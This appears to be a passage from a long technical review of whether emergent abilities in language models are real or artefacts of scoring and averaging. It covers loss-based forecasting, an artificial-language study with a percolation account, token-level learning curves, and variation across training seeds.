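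Berti and colleagues also report a case where the loss itself changes abruptly with model size. Gu and colleagues trained models on a mixture of web text and invented biographies. Models below a certain size memorised almost none of the biographies, while larger ones began to learn them. The transition appeared in the validation loss, so all-or-nothing scoring can't have caused it. Gu and colleagues propose that a small model can reduce its loss more by using its limited capacity on web text, and that the rarer facts become worth learning only when the model has enough capacity.

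### Whether exact match is the score that matters

Even a jump that comes entirely from the scoring rule can matter to someone using the model. Wei gives the example of asking ChatGPT for 15 + 23. The user wants 38, and an answer of 37 is no help, even if it would earn partial credit. A computer program is also no help if one wrong character stops it from running. For such tasks, exact match measures what users need, although it may give a misleading picture of how the model learned.

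Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) makes a similar point with the example of an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jumps get steadily higher with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply once they get near one metre. Many reasoning tasks resemble a series of hurdles, because one mistake can make every later step wrong. Progress on each step is hard to measure if nobody knows in advance which steps a task requires. Developers may then be able to predict a model's overall loss but not which new problems it will solve.

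Wei therefore judges continuous scores by whether they can predict exact match. Researchers who know the loss and accuracy of several small models could predict the loss of a larger one and then convert it into an accuracy. In the blog post, Wei wrote that there was no substantial evidence that this worked for exact match or multiple-choice accuracy. Small errors in the predicted loss could also become large errors in the predicted accuracy. Under the shortcut formula, raising token accuracy from 0.98 to 0.99 on a 50-token target raises exact match from 0.36 to 0.61.

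### Predicting pass rates and exact match

Later studies have had some success, mostly over limited ranges. Krajewski and colleagues recount that OpenAI had already forecast part of GPT-4's programming performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. OpenAI forecast the average logarithm of the pass rate (the share of a model's attempts at a problem that pass all the tests). Larger models sometimes did worse on individual problems, even though the average improved smoothly.

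In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of forecast systematically on the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They used 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from a harder set of competition mathematics. For each problem, they sampled many answers and estimated pass-at-k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. The probability of success can rise continuously even though each attempt is still scored as right or wrong.

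They compared three ways to predict the pass rate of the largest model on GSM8K. One uses training compute, another uses the number of parameters and training tokens, and the last uses the probability that a model gives to a written reference solution. The compute formula has the same form as Krajewski and colleagues' equation, plus a constant E:

−log(pass-at-k) = E + A/C^α

C is again training compute, and they fitted E, A and α separately for each k. E sets a limit that more compute can't overcome.

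To test the formula, they fitted it to models trained with less compute and compared its forecast with the result for the 12-billion-parameter model. For 1 or 100 attempts, forecasts were reliable when the fit included models with at least about a hundredth of the final model's compute. The remaining error was about 10 per cent of −log(pass-at-k). An error of that size would put the forecast at about 1.4 or 3.0 per cent if the true pass rate were 2 per cent, and at about 47 or 54 per cent if it were 50 per cent. For 10,000 attempts, reliable forecasts required models with at least about a thirtieth of the final compute, and the relative error was larger.

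The reference-solution method predicted the final score about as well as the other two, but its fitted constants were more stable. They hardly changed even when the fit used only models trained with 100,000 times less compute than the final one. The constants in the other two formulas settled only when the fit included models within a factor of about 30 to 300 of the final model's compute. But the reference-solution formula requires the large model's probability for the reference solutions. To forecast a model that doesn't exist yet, a developer would have to predict that probability first, which is the first half of the procedure Wei described.

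A good fit within one model family is also weak evidence about other families. For Pythia with one attempt on GSM8K, E was about 2, which implies that the pass rate could never exceed exp(−2), or about 14 per cent, however much compute its developers used. Berti and colleagues report a score of 96.4 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Better training data and methods had changed the curve, so extending Pythia's would have missed most of the improvement.

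It is easier to predict accuracy from the probability of the correct answer on multiple-choice tests, where the answer is one of a few fixed options. For exact-match and programming tasks, Krajewski and colleagues find it unclear which probability to use. A mathematical solution can take many forms, and a model may give the reference solution a low probability while often solving the problem another way. They therefore predict the final score directly from compute. As reported earlier, their average errors on exact-match benchmarks are 2 to 6 percentage points.

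In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue that averaging the loss over all tokens also discards useful information. They trained a neural network on results from publicly available model checkpoints to extrapolate accuracy. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. It also worked on model families and tasks outside its training data. The average can still hide large errors on a few tasks, most likely those where accuracy jumps suddenly.

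Continuous scores have also helped developers choose training data. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes DataDecide, an experiment with 25 collections of training text and 14 model scales. Researchers could use scores based on the probability of correct answers to pick the better of two collections more than 80 per cent of the time on five benchmarks, with 0.01 per cent of the target model's compute. Two of the five, MBPP and HumanEval, require the model to write working programs. Picking the better collection is easier than predicting a score or the model size at which it will start to rise.

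Forecasting the onset requires a different method, because small models score near zero and give little to extrapolate from. PassUntil addresses this by using very large numbers of samples. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* also describes 2024 work by Snell and colleagues, who instead gave small models extra training on the task. This makes the rise appear in smaller models, and they used the size of the shift to estimate where the rise would occur without the extra training.

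## A controlled test on an artificial language

Published language models are poorly suited to studying when an ability appears, because they come in few sizes, their training data differ, and nobody knows exactly which skills a benchmark question requires. Lubana and colleagues avoided these problems by writing the rules of an artificial language and training small models on it. Throughout training, they tested how well the models had learned both the rules and the tasks. Their preprint came out in 2024, and the version published in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, covers the same experiments and adds a direct reply to Schaeffer and colleagues' argument about scores.

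### The language and the model

Every sentence has a subject and a verb phrase. In the simplest sentences, the verb phrase either describes the subject, as in "the man is tall", or relates it to an object, as in "the man walked to the library". Conjunctions can join several subjects, objects or verb phrases, so sentences range from 4 to 75 tokens, with an average of about 10.

Besides the grammar, the language has rules about which words belong together. It has 900 subjects and objects, which Lubana and colleagues call entities, and 18,000 properties, such as being tall. Both are split evenly into 10 classes, so each class has 90 entities and 1,800 properties. An entity can have any property in its own class but no others. The training text pairs each entity with a random 15 per cent of its valid properties, or 270 of the 1,800. The other valid pairs never appear in the training text, so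 the model has to infer them. Separate rules determine which subjects and objects can go with each of the 200 verbs.

The model is a Transformer, the standard architecture for language models, with two blocks, two attention heads per block, and internal representations of 128 numbers per token. It trains for up to 100,000 steps on 128 new sentences per step, so it hardly ever sees a sentence twice. This makes the results hard to explain as "grokking", in which a model first memorises a fixed training set and does well on new examples only much later. The published curves average three seeds, and each score comes from 1,000 test strings.

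### Three phases of learning

The model learns the grammar first. It starts to write grammatical sentences after about 100 steps, or 12,800 training sentences. Per-token accuracy on unscrambling begins to rise at the same point, but the model still performs poorly on unscrambling and conditional generation.

Near step 1,000, grammaticality reaches its maximum for the first time, and the share of sentences that obey the verb rules rises from almost zero to almost 100 per cent. The loss also drops suddenly, most clearly on free generation. Shortly afterwards, every score on unscrambling and conditional generation jumps. On unscrambling, most of the gain comes from relational sentences, which have a verb and an object.

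The model takes much longer to learn the rules for properties. Until about step 10,000, it matches entities with properties only slightly better than the 10 per cent it would get by guessing. The success rate then climbs to between 30 and 35 per cent, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, so it rises about as much between steps 10,000 and 20,000 as between steps 20,000 and 40,000. This third change is a kink in the curve rather than a jump. Unscrambling and conditional generation start to improve again after a short delay.

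Lubana and colleagues also examined the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next prediction. By step 1,000, attention had concentrated on a few tokens. The pattern settled by about step 5,000 for relational sentences, but for descriptive sentences, attention to the subject increased substantially only after step 30,000. These observations don't depend on any scoring rule, and they show the same order as the scores, with relational sentences before descriptive ones. But the published attention maps cover only five checkpoints, too few to date either change precisely.

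### A stricter definition of emergence

Lubana and colleagues think that a sudden improvement on one task is not enough to call an ability emergent. Their definition has three conditions:

- performance improves discontinuously on a task that requires the ability
- several tasks improve in this way at the same time
- the model learns a regularity in the data, and progress on the ability correlates with learning that regularity

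The preprint used "nonlinear" instead of "discontinuous" in its first two conditions. Almost any learning curve is nonlinear, including the smooth curves that Schaeffer and colleagues produced with their formula, so that wording would have excluded very little. The published wording is stricter, but no finite set of checkpoints can prove a literal discontinuity.

The other two conditions do more to rule out a scoring artefact. An unsuitable score for unscrambling can't cause a simultaneous jump in conditional generation or in a separate check of the verb rules. All three improved within a short stretch of training near step 1,000. But the third condition requires only a correlation, and the model might learn two things at about the same time for unrelated reasons.

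### Which changes appear under partial credit

Lubana and colleagues say that their results do not depend on the choice of score, because partial-credit scores also change suddenly. The evidence for this is good near step 1,000, where the loss on each task drops as the other scores improve, since exact match can't have caused a drop in the loss. In their reply to Schaeffer and colleagues, they add that the losses on individual tasks don't follow a power law, although the formula behind the scoring explanation assumes one for every token.

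A test with sentence probabilities supports the same conclusion. Lubana and colleagues measured the probability the model assigned to valid sentences, grammatical sentences that broke the rules about which words belong together, and sentences with their words shuffled. While the model was learning the grammar, the valid and the rule-breaking sentences both became more probable. Then the valid ones suddenly became even more probable, while the rule-breaking ones became much less probable. Probability is a continuous score, and a general change in the model's confidence would not shift the probabilities of the two kinds of sentence in opposite directions.

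The rise in per-token accuracy near step 100 is weaker evidence, because the model could have gained those points without unscrambling anything. In one published example, the input is "has eAdj19 descriptor1496 pAdj7 subj5" and the target is "eAdj19 subj5 has pAdj7 descriptor1496". "Has" is one of only two linking verbs in the language. A model that ignored the input but always put a linking verb in third place would get that word right half the time, which adds 0.1 to per-token accuracy on a five-word sentence. Its exact-match score would be practically zero, since the last word is one of 18,000. The early rise therefore shows when the model learned grammar, which unscrambling requires, but not when it learned to unscramble. Measuring how many of the output's words come from the input could separate the two, but Lubana and colleagues do not include this among their unscrambling scores.

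Partial credit has the opposite problem near step 10,000: it makes a real change hard to see. Lubana and colleagues concede that the later improvement in per-token accuracy is "only visible when zoomed". They say this is because the score does not respect the order of the sentence, and they treat the score as equivalent to token edit distance. But their formula compares the output with the target position by position, so order matters a great deal. A simpler explanation is that the descriptor is much harder to learn than the other tokens. Once the model gets the rest of the example right, learning the descriptor raises per-token accuracy only from 0.8 to 1.

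Descriptors are probably hard because they are rare. Each of the 18,000 descriptors appears only once every few hundred training steps, while each of the 200 verbs appears every few steps. By step 10,000, a typical descriptor has appeared in only a handful of unscrambling examples. The model can unscramble the example sentence without the rules about properties, because the five words are all different parts of speech and the grammar allows only one order. The remaining difficulty is copying the right descriptor into the last position.

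Sentence length can't explain why the model learned descriptive sentences later. To score descriptive and relational sentences separately, Lubana and colleagues selected test sentences by length. Sentences of up to 6 tokens are about 94 per cent descriptive, and those of 7 to 9 tokens are about 85 per cent relational. If token accuracy were equal, the shorter sentences would score higher on exact match. But the model learned to unscramble the longer sentences first, so the order reflects the sentences' content.

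Exact match also has a ceiling on some relational sentences. In "eAdj16 subj102 adv9 verb64 in eAdj1 obj41", both adjectives are the kind used with entities, and no rule ties either one to the subject or the object. Even a perfect model would have to guess which goes where, so on sentences like this it would average 0.5 on exact match and 0.86 on per-token accuracy. Lubana and colleagues report that exact match levels off between its first rise and the improvement on descriptive sentences. Some of the missing score at that stage may come from this ambiguity rather than from anything the model has yet to learn.

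### The percolation account

Lubana and colleagues explain why the model learns properties late using percolation theory, which describes how a network becomes connected as links are added at random. In their network, a link joins an entity to a property when the training text has paired them. Suppose the text pairs "man" with "eat" and "jump", and "lawyer" with "eat". Following the links from "lawyer" to "eat" to "man" to "jump", one might infer that a lawyer can jump, although the text never pairs the two. With few links, the network consists of many small clusters and supports few such inferences. Once the number of links passes a threshold, one cluster grows to include a large share of the network.

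For E entities and K properties, the threshold is about √(EK) links, or roughly 4,000 for 900 entities and 18,000 properties. If the number of links grows in proportion to training steps, the model should start to infer new pairs at a step proportional to √K.

Lubana and colleagues tested this by varying the number of properties from 14,800 to 38,800. The model learned the grammar and the verb rules at about the same step in every case. It learned the rules for properties later when there were more of them, and in free generation the delay was close to the predicted square-root scaling. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between learning curves, because the change affected only the skills it was supposed to affect.

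In percolation of this kind, the large cluster has zero size at the threshold and then grows in proportion to the distance past it, which produces a kink. If percolation explains how the model learns properties, that learning is continuous and does not meet the first condition of the published definition, read literally.

The account also has trouble explaining when the threshold occurs. By Lubana and colleagues' own estimate, about a quarter of the sentences are descriptive, so the model sees 4,000 pairs within about 130 steps, not 10,000 steps. The model may need to see each pair several times, and Lubana and colleagues assume at least four times in a separate calculation. This would move the threshold into the thousands of steps, but it would also change how much adding properties is predicted to delay it. More properties mean more possible pairs, so each pair comes up less often. If a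 link forms only after r sightings, the threshold step grows roughly as K^(1 − 1/(2r)). The exponent is 0.5 for r = 1 and 0.875 for r = 4. The data don't clearly distinguish between these exponents. For one score in free generation, Lubana and colleagues found that any exponent between 0.5 and 1 could fit, and preferred 0.5 after plotting the curves another way.

Lubana and colleagues also argue that the model infers unseen pairs instead of just memorising those in the training text. They calculate that a model relying on memory could pass at most 15 to 20 per cent of property checks around step 10,000, well below the 30 to 35 per cent that theirs eventually reached. This limit makes sense for randomly chosen pairs, but in free generation the model chooses the pair itself. If it used memorised pairs a third of the time and guessed otherwise, it would pass 40 per cent of the checks without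 inferring anything. The sentence probabilities are better evidence, because sentences with training pairs were only very slightly more probable than sentences with any valid pairs, most of which the model had never seen.

### A different delay for each score

Lubana and colleagues repeated the comparison on unscrambling, which gave the most important result for the timing of learning. For each score, they estimated how strongly the step at which the model starts to improve on descriptive sentences depends on the number of properties. The step grows in proportion to K^a, where K is the number of properties and a is the estimated exponent. The last column gives the delay when the number of properties rises from 14,800 to 38,800, a factor of 2.6.

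| Score on unscrambling | Exponent | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1.5 | 4.2 times |
| Per-token accuracy | 1.5 | 4.2 times |
| Average probability of the right descriptor | 1.5 | 4.2 times |
| Normalised rank of the right descriptor | 0.5 | 1.6 times |
| Log-likelihood of the correct sentence | 2.0 | 6.9 times |

Normalised rank is the correct descriptor's place in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, divided by the number of properties. Log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability of the whole target sentence. Suppose that with 14,800 properties the change appeared at step 10,000 on every score. With 38,800 properties, it would appear at about step 16,000 on normalised rank, 42,000 on exact match and 69,000 on log-likelihood.

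Exact match and per-token accuracy have the same exponent, so switching from all-or-nothing scoring to partial credit does not change this delay. The disagreement is between continuous scores. It also goes beyond the effect of sentence length described earlier, which moves the half-rise point but not the kink. If all these scores were different ways of plotting one underlying skill, their kinks would be at the same step for any number of properties.

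Rank and exact match probably depend on different skills. A model that knows only which class a descriptor must come from can narrow 18,000 candidates to 1,800. This lowers the average normalised rank from about 0.5 to about 0.05, which is most of the possible improvement. But the model still has only a 1 in 1,800 chance of choosing the right descriptor, so exact match stays near zero. Rank therefore mainly measures knowledge of the classes, and its exponent of 0.5 matches the one for property rules in free generation. To score on exact match, the model also has to pick out the particular descriptor in the input.

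This weakens the claim that learning the rules for properties triggers the improvement in unscrambling. Going from 14,800 to 38,800 properties delays learning the rules by a factor of 1.6 and the improvement in unscrambling by a factor of 4.2. If one triggered the other, both should be delayed by the same factor. Knowing the classes may still help with unscrambling, but something else seems to determine when the model succeeds. Lubana and colleagues suggest that the model also has to learn a mechanism for unscrambling, and they have no explanation for the exponent of 1.5.

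The exponents are rough estimates. Lubana and colleagues divided the training steps by different powers of K and judged which power made the curves for different languages line up best. This method gives no margin of error and assumes that the curves have the same shape. To check the unscrambling result, they fitted two straight lines to each curve and took the point where the lines met as the training step at which the change occurred. That gave an exponent of 1.4, compared with the original 1.5. Because the number of properties varied only by a factor of 2.6, a 10 per cent error in the measured delay changes the exponent by about 0.1. Errors of that size could explain the difference between 1.4 and 1.5, but not between 0.5 and 1.5.

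The exponent also depends on other features of the language. With 1,800 entities instead of 900, it rose to about 2 for exact match and per-token accuracy but stayed at 0.5 for rank. With two classes instead of ten, the exponent for exact match and per-token accuracy went back to 1.5. A developer therefore could not use the exponent from one language to predict when a model would learn to unscramble another.

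### Later experiments with small models

Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta (2026), in *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages*, used only loss to determine when a model had learned. They trained two-layer Transformers to predict the last token of four-token sequences from randomly generated grammars, with fresh data at every step. Because they knew the grammars, they could calculate the lowest possible loss for a model that uses all three earlier tokens and for one that uses only the third.

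With dense grammars, in which each symbol can expand in many ways, the loss fell in two stages. It first dropped to the lowest level possible using the third token alone. In the main example, it stayed there while the number of steps increased about a thousandfold, then dropped again as the model learned to use the other two tokens. With sparse grammars, in which each symbol has only a few likely expansions, the loss fell in one stage. Long plateaus and late drops can therefore occur even when the score is not all-or-nothing, depending on the language.

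The number of steps also depended on the vocabulary size V. In dense grammars, it was proportional to V for the first stage and V³ for the second. In sparse grammars, it was roughly proportional to √V. Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta trace the square root to Adam, the algorithm that adjusted the model's parameters. When a token becomes rarer, the useful signal in each batch shrinks in proportion to the token's frequency, but the noise shrinks only with the square root of that frequency. Adam scales its adjustments relative to the noise, so learning also slows only with the square root.

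Lubana and colleagues also used Adam, and adding properties to their language makes each one rarer. Their exponent of 0.5 might therefore come from the training algorithm instead of percolation. This is only a possibility, because the derivation applies to a much simpler model. Repeating the experiment with another algorithm would help to test it, since percolation depends on which pairs the model has seen, and those would stay the same.

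Exponents can also change with the point on a single curve used to mark when learning happens. For the first stage in dense grammars, Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta found an exponent of 1.05 when they used the point where half of the fall in loss was complete, and 1.45 when they used the point where 90 per cent was complete. For the same models and the same score, doubling the vocabulary would delay learning by a factor of 2.1 using the first point and 2.7 using the second.

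Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, also found that the timing of sudden learning follows power laws that depend on the task's structure. They studied how small Transformers learn to attend to a few relevant tokens. Copying a descriptor from a scrambled sentence probably requires this kind of attention, so learning it is a plausible cause of the extra delay in unscrambling. However, they tested a different task, a variant of linear regression.

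A model can change internally while its learning curve is flat. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, found that shallow Transformers often had a partial solution well before their performance suddenly improved. The models' attention slowly approached the right pattern during the plateau, and intervening on it changed how long the plateau lasted. Their outputs also tended to be repetitive during the plateau. Repetition can distort partial-credit scores, since a model that writes the same common word in every position will get some positions right.

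Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for sudden changes in generated text that has no target. They trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare one character at a time, using five seeds. Between about epochs 230 and 250 (an epoch is normally one pass through the training text), several statistics of its output changed together. The variety of incorrect words peaked and then collapsed, and the average length of correct words began to rise from about 1.5 characters to 2.5. The loss showed no corresponding change.

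Hong and Hong's measures all start from an all-or-nothing decision about whether a word occurs in the training text, so they may still have the problem Schaeffer and colleagues described, although Hong and Hong argue that they avoid it by being continuous. Suppose words of one to five letters are equally common, and each letter is right with the same probability, independently of the others. Raising that probability smoothly from 0.35 to 0.77 would increase the average length of correct words from 1.5 to 2.5 letters, because long words need more letters to be right. The model's greedy decoding adds another threshold. Since all the measures come from the same labelled words, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measures would be. The change may still be real, but showing that would require a score without these thresholds, such as the probability the model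 gives to whole words.

*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) used such a score to study how language models learn English grammar. Each test pairs a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one, and the model is correct if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The continuous score is the difference between the two log-probabilities. For most grammatical phenomena, this difference generally grew while accuracy rose, so the threshold in the accuracy score did not create the improvement. The overall training loss fell smoothly throughout, even though the model learned different parts of the grammar at different times.

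## What averages over sentences and training runs conceal

Exact match can make gradual learning look sudden, but averaging can have the opposite effect. Most learning curves average over test items, and some also average over training runs. If a model learns many things abruptly but at different times, the average rises smoothly, and switching to partial credit doesn't reveal the jumps.

### One hundred types of sentence

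Suppose a test contains 100 equally common types of ten-word sentence, such as questions, commands and sentences with a relative clause. The model learns the first type at step 100, the second at step 200, and so on up to step 10,000. Before it learns a type, it gets four words in ten right on those sentences, but no whole sentence. Afterwards it gets every sentence of that type right.

| Step | Types learned | Average exact match | Average per-token accuracy |
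|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 2,500 | 25 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 7,500 | 75 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1 | 1 |

Both averages appear to rise in a straight line, reaching half their total rise at step 5,000. Each new type adds 0.01 to exact match and 0.006 to per-token accuracy. With 1,000 randomly drawn sentences, the sampling error near the middle of the exact-match curve is about ±0.03, which hides the individual jumps.

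A model that improved gradually on all 100 types at once could produce the same two curves. At step 5,000, the first model is perfect on 50 types and fails completely on the other 50, while the second gets about half the sentences right in every type. To tell them apart, researchers have to score each type separately, as Lubana and colleagues did for descriptive and relational sentences.

If the jumps are spaced differently, the average has a different shape. Zhao gives a simple model in which the total loss is the summed frequency of the skills the model has not yet learned:

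loss(t) ≈ sum of p_i over all skills i not yet learned at step t

Suppose the k-th most common skill has a frequency proportional to 1/k², and the model learns it at step 10k², after seeing it a fixed number of times. The frequencies of the remaining skills add up to roughly 1/k, so the loss falls approximately as one over the square root of the number of steps. This is a power law with an exponent of 0.5, even though the model learns each skill in a single step. The 11th skill removes about 9 per cent of the remaining loss and the 101st about 1 per cent, so the jumps also get harder to see as training goes on.

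A power law in the average loss therefore doesn't show that the individual tokens follow one, as the formula behind the scoring explanation assumes.

In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens of mixed text and code, and recorded its loss on each token of a fixed validation set at successive checkpoints. The average loss followed a power law after the initial stage of training, but the loss on a single token typically stayed high, fell over a limited stretch of training, and then leveled off.

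They fitted an S-shaped curve to each token and took its midpoint as the token's learning time. Many tokens were learned early, and progressively fewer were learned later. When they gave every token the same curve shape, shifted to that token's learning time, the result still reproduced the rate at which the overall loss fell. Common tokens were learned before rare ones, and tokens predictable from a few preceding words before those that needed a long context.

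Wang and colleagues also ran an experiment much like the example with 100 sentence types. They trained a small model on arithmetic expressions of ten different lengths, all equally common. The model learned the shortest expressions first and the longest last, while the average loss fell in a nearly straight line.

Their evidence that tokens improve at different times is strong, but their evidence about how suddenly each token improves is weaker. An S-curve can be steep or shallow, so fitting one gives a learning time even for a token whose loss falls slowly.

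### Splitting the loss into directions

Even the loss on a single token can combine several changes. To write the tens digit of a sum, for instance, a model has to add two digits and also account for a carry from the column to the right. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed a method for separating such changes. It treats the model's parameters as coordinates, so that training traces a path through a space with one dimension per parameter. The method has five steps:

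1. At regular intervals along the path, find the direction in which the training loss curves most sharply, leaving out directions already chosen.
2. For each token and direction, estimate how much the movement between neighbouring checkpoints changed the loss. This is the slope of the token's loss in that direction times the distance moved, plus a correction for curvature.
3. Add up these changes over training, which gives one curve per token and direction.
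4. Discard the directions in which the average loss rose. In each remaining direction, also discard the tokens whose own loss rose.
5. Group the tokens whose curves have similar shapes, separately for each direction, so that one token can belong to several groups.

Suppose that between two checkpoints the parameters move 0.1 units along each of two directions. If a token's loss has a slope of −3 along the first direction and +3 along the second, the two movements change the loss by −0.3 and +0.3. These changes cancel, so the token's ordinary loss curve stays flat even though the separate curve for each direction moves.

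Kangaslahti and colleagues first tested the method on a three-layer model that added three-digit numbers. They knew which digits of each answer required a carry, so they could check the groups. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digits by position but not by whether they involved a carry. In the group richest in carries, 51 per cent of the tokens involved one, hardly more than the 45 per cent or so that random digits produce. In the new method's best group, 97 per cent did, and that group contained 74 per cent of the carries it could have included.

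Some of this gain comes from searching 50 directions instead of one set of loss curves, since random directions also produced a group with 90 per cent carries. The choice of direction mattered more for finding changes late in training, after the overall loss had levelled off at about step 1,000. Of the groups found with the chosen directions, 35.5 per cent had their main change after that step, compared with 3.1 per cent for random directions and none for ordinary loss curves.

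These percentages are not counts of sudden jumps, though. Kangaslahti and colleagues date the breakthrough in a curve f by finding the step t that maximises this expression, where Δ is 100 steps:

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

Every curve has such a maximum, even a smooth one. The formula also suits a rising score better than a falling loss. On a loss curve, it marks the end of the fall instead of the start, so a change that began before step 1,000 could count as late.

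The English experiment used a three-layer model with 40 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia. Of 30 directions, 26 passed the filter, and 22 of these had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group contained places where the model had to predict "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, the loss for noun phrases that rename the noun before them fell when the loss for similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list, rose, and vice versa. Several groups changed sharply along one direction while their ordinary loss stayed smooth.

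Nobody had labelled the English text with the skills it required, so these descriptions are harder to verify than the carries. A jump along one direction also may not change what the model writes, because movement along other directions can cancel it. The method can therefore show that something changed during a smooth stretch of training, but it can't by itself show when a model learned to write a particular kind of sentence.

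### Staggered and simultaneous jumps in BERT

Averages hide jumps only when the jumps come at different times. In ordinary BERT, the change in grammar described earlier was visible in the overall loss. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* reports that the loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000 with all three seeds. Attention to grammatically linked words rose sharply at the start of this fall, and accuracy on the grammar test started rising shortly afterwards.

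The researchers also trained a version of BERT with a penalty for attending to grammatically linked words. Its loss began to fall earlier, at about step 6,000, and then declined gradually. Meanwhile, its ability to fill in a missing word improved in a series of jumps, first when given a long stretch of surrounding text and then with shorter and shorter stretches. In ordinary BERT, the jumps for all lengths appeared to happen together, which would help explain why its loss fell much more steeply.

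The comparison isn't conclusive, because ordinary BERT's jumps came when the saved checkpoints were further apart, so those jumps may also have been staggered, but over an interval too short to detect. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) points out that even a single jump on one task could come from learning one reusable computation or from learning several things partially or jointly.

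### Averages over learners

Psychologists have dealt with the same problem in averages over people and animals. In *Slow or sudden*, Moore and Kuchibhotla (2022) trace warnings against group learning curves back to the 1930s and note that Estes took up the subject in the 1950s. Smith and Ell (2015), in *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, demonstrate the problem with 50 simulated learners. Each jumps from guessing to near-perfect accuracy, but at a different time, so their average rises gradually.

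To fix this, they line up the learners at the point where each first reaches a criterion, in this case 83 per cent correct over a long run of trials, before averaging, and the jump reappears. When they did this with real people learning to sort images by a simple rule, accuracy rose by about 40 percentage points within six trials.

Lining up curves in this way can also exaggerate a jump. It excludes very good blocks from the trials just before the criterion, because they would have counted as part of the successful run, and it excludes bad blocks from the trials just after. Using simulated learners whose true ability they had set, Smith and Ell found this effect negligible for a jump as large as the one in their data, but a smaller jump would need its own check. Wang and colleagues' token curves call for the same caution, because they were aligned on learning times estimated from the same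 noisy curves.

### Hundreds of seeds for one task

For language models, the learners are training runs with different seeds. Zhao and colleagues trained small models on addition, with 200 seeds at each model size, and on counting, with 250. The addition models were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers. The counting models were trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and had to continue to 60.

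At many model sizes, the exact-match scores formed two clusters, one of runs that failed on the longer problems and one of runs that mostly succeeded. As the models grew, more runs landed in the upper cluster. An invented example shows how this can make a typical run jump while the mean rises gradually. Successful runs score 0.9 here and failed runs score 0:

| Model size | Share of runs that succeed | Mean score | Most common score |
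|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 30% | 0.27 | 0 |
| Second | 45% | 0.41 | 0 |
| Third | 55% | 0.50 | 0.9 |
| Largest | 70% | 0.63 | 0.9 |

A researcher who trained one model of each size would have a 39 per cent chance of seeing a single clean jump, which could come at any of the three larger sizes, and a 10 per cent chance of seeing no change. In the other 51 per cent of cases, a larger model would do worse than a smaller one at least once.

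The real results on addition had the same pattern. The most common score jumped at a certain width or depth, while the mean, the share of runs scoring above 20 per cent, and the average score of those runs all changed more gradually. The main exception was the step from two layers to three, where highly successful runs suddenly appeared. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity the task requires. These runs appeared at a smaller size than the jump in the most common score, so a researcher with one run per size would probably have placed the threshold too high. Even 200 seeds can't establish an exact threshold, because if none of them succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.5 per cent.

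On the counting task, the mean fell and then recovered as the models became wider. It dipped because fewer runs succeeded at some widths. The runs that did succeed kept improving as width increased.

### The largest loss on any one token

These scores all come from exact match, so the two clusters could be an artefact of the scoring. If the runs' token accuracies were spread evenly between 0.85 and 1, the formula p^L would turn them into many scores near zero and a thin spread of higher ones on 40-digit answers.

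Zhao and colleagues therefore rescored the runs with the continuous measure described earlier, the largest loss on any one token. They preferred this to the average loss because a failing run may get only a few digits wrong. If a model gives 39 digits of an answer a probability of 0.999 and the last one a probability of 0.1, its average loss is only 0.06, even though it would rarely produce the whole answer. Its largest loss is 2.3, which reflects that failure.

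Exact match did not create the two clusters, since they remained on addition when Zhao and colleagues used the highest loss of any token, and also when they used the lowest probability. Checking both is useful because loss is a logarithm, which stretches out differences between very small probabilities and could separate runs that are otherwise similar. On counting, the failing runs were more spread out, but a group with high loss was still visible at the sizes where exact match had shown the clearest split.

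### Turning statements into questions

Zhao and colleagues found the same kind of split in a sentence task. The model must turn a statement into a question by moving an auxiliary verb to the front, so that "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" becomes "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" The correct rule is to move the main verb's auxiliary. A simpler rule, moving the first auxiliary in the sentence, produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

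All the questions in the training data fit both rules. The evidence for which rule to use came from other examples, in which the model only had to copy a statement. Some of these statements had a clause in the middle, as in the unicorn example, which encourages a model to represent sentence structure. The rest had the extra clause at the end. Zhao and colleagues varied the proportions of the two kinds of statement and trained models with 80 seeds for each mixture. They then tested the models only on sentences for which the two rules give different answers.

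When 10 per cent of the copied statements were of the revealing kind, mean accuracy jumped from near 0 to about 80 per cent. Most runs scored 80 to 100 per cent and had largely adopted the correct rule, while others scored 0 and had adopted the simpler one. Hardly any run scored 80 per cent by half-learning a rule. The jump in the mean shows that averaging over seeds doesn't always produce a smooth curve. The split between runs remained even when all the copied statements were of the revealing kind.

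Model size also affected how accuracy varied between models. With 90 per cent revealing statements, three-layer models clustered around 70 per cent accuracy, which means individual models applied the rules inconsistently. Most six-layer models scored 100 per cent and a few scored 0. Either group could have a mean of 70 per cent, so the mean alone would not distinguish them.

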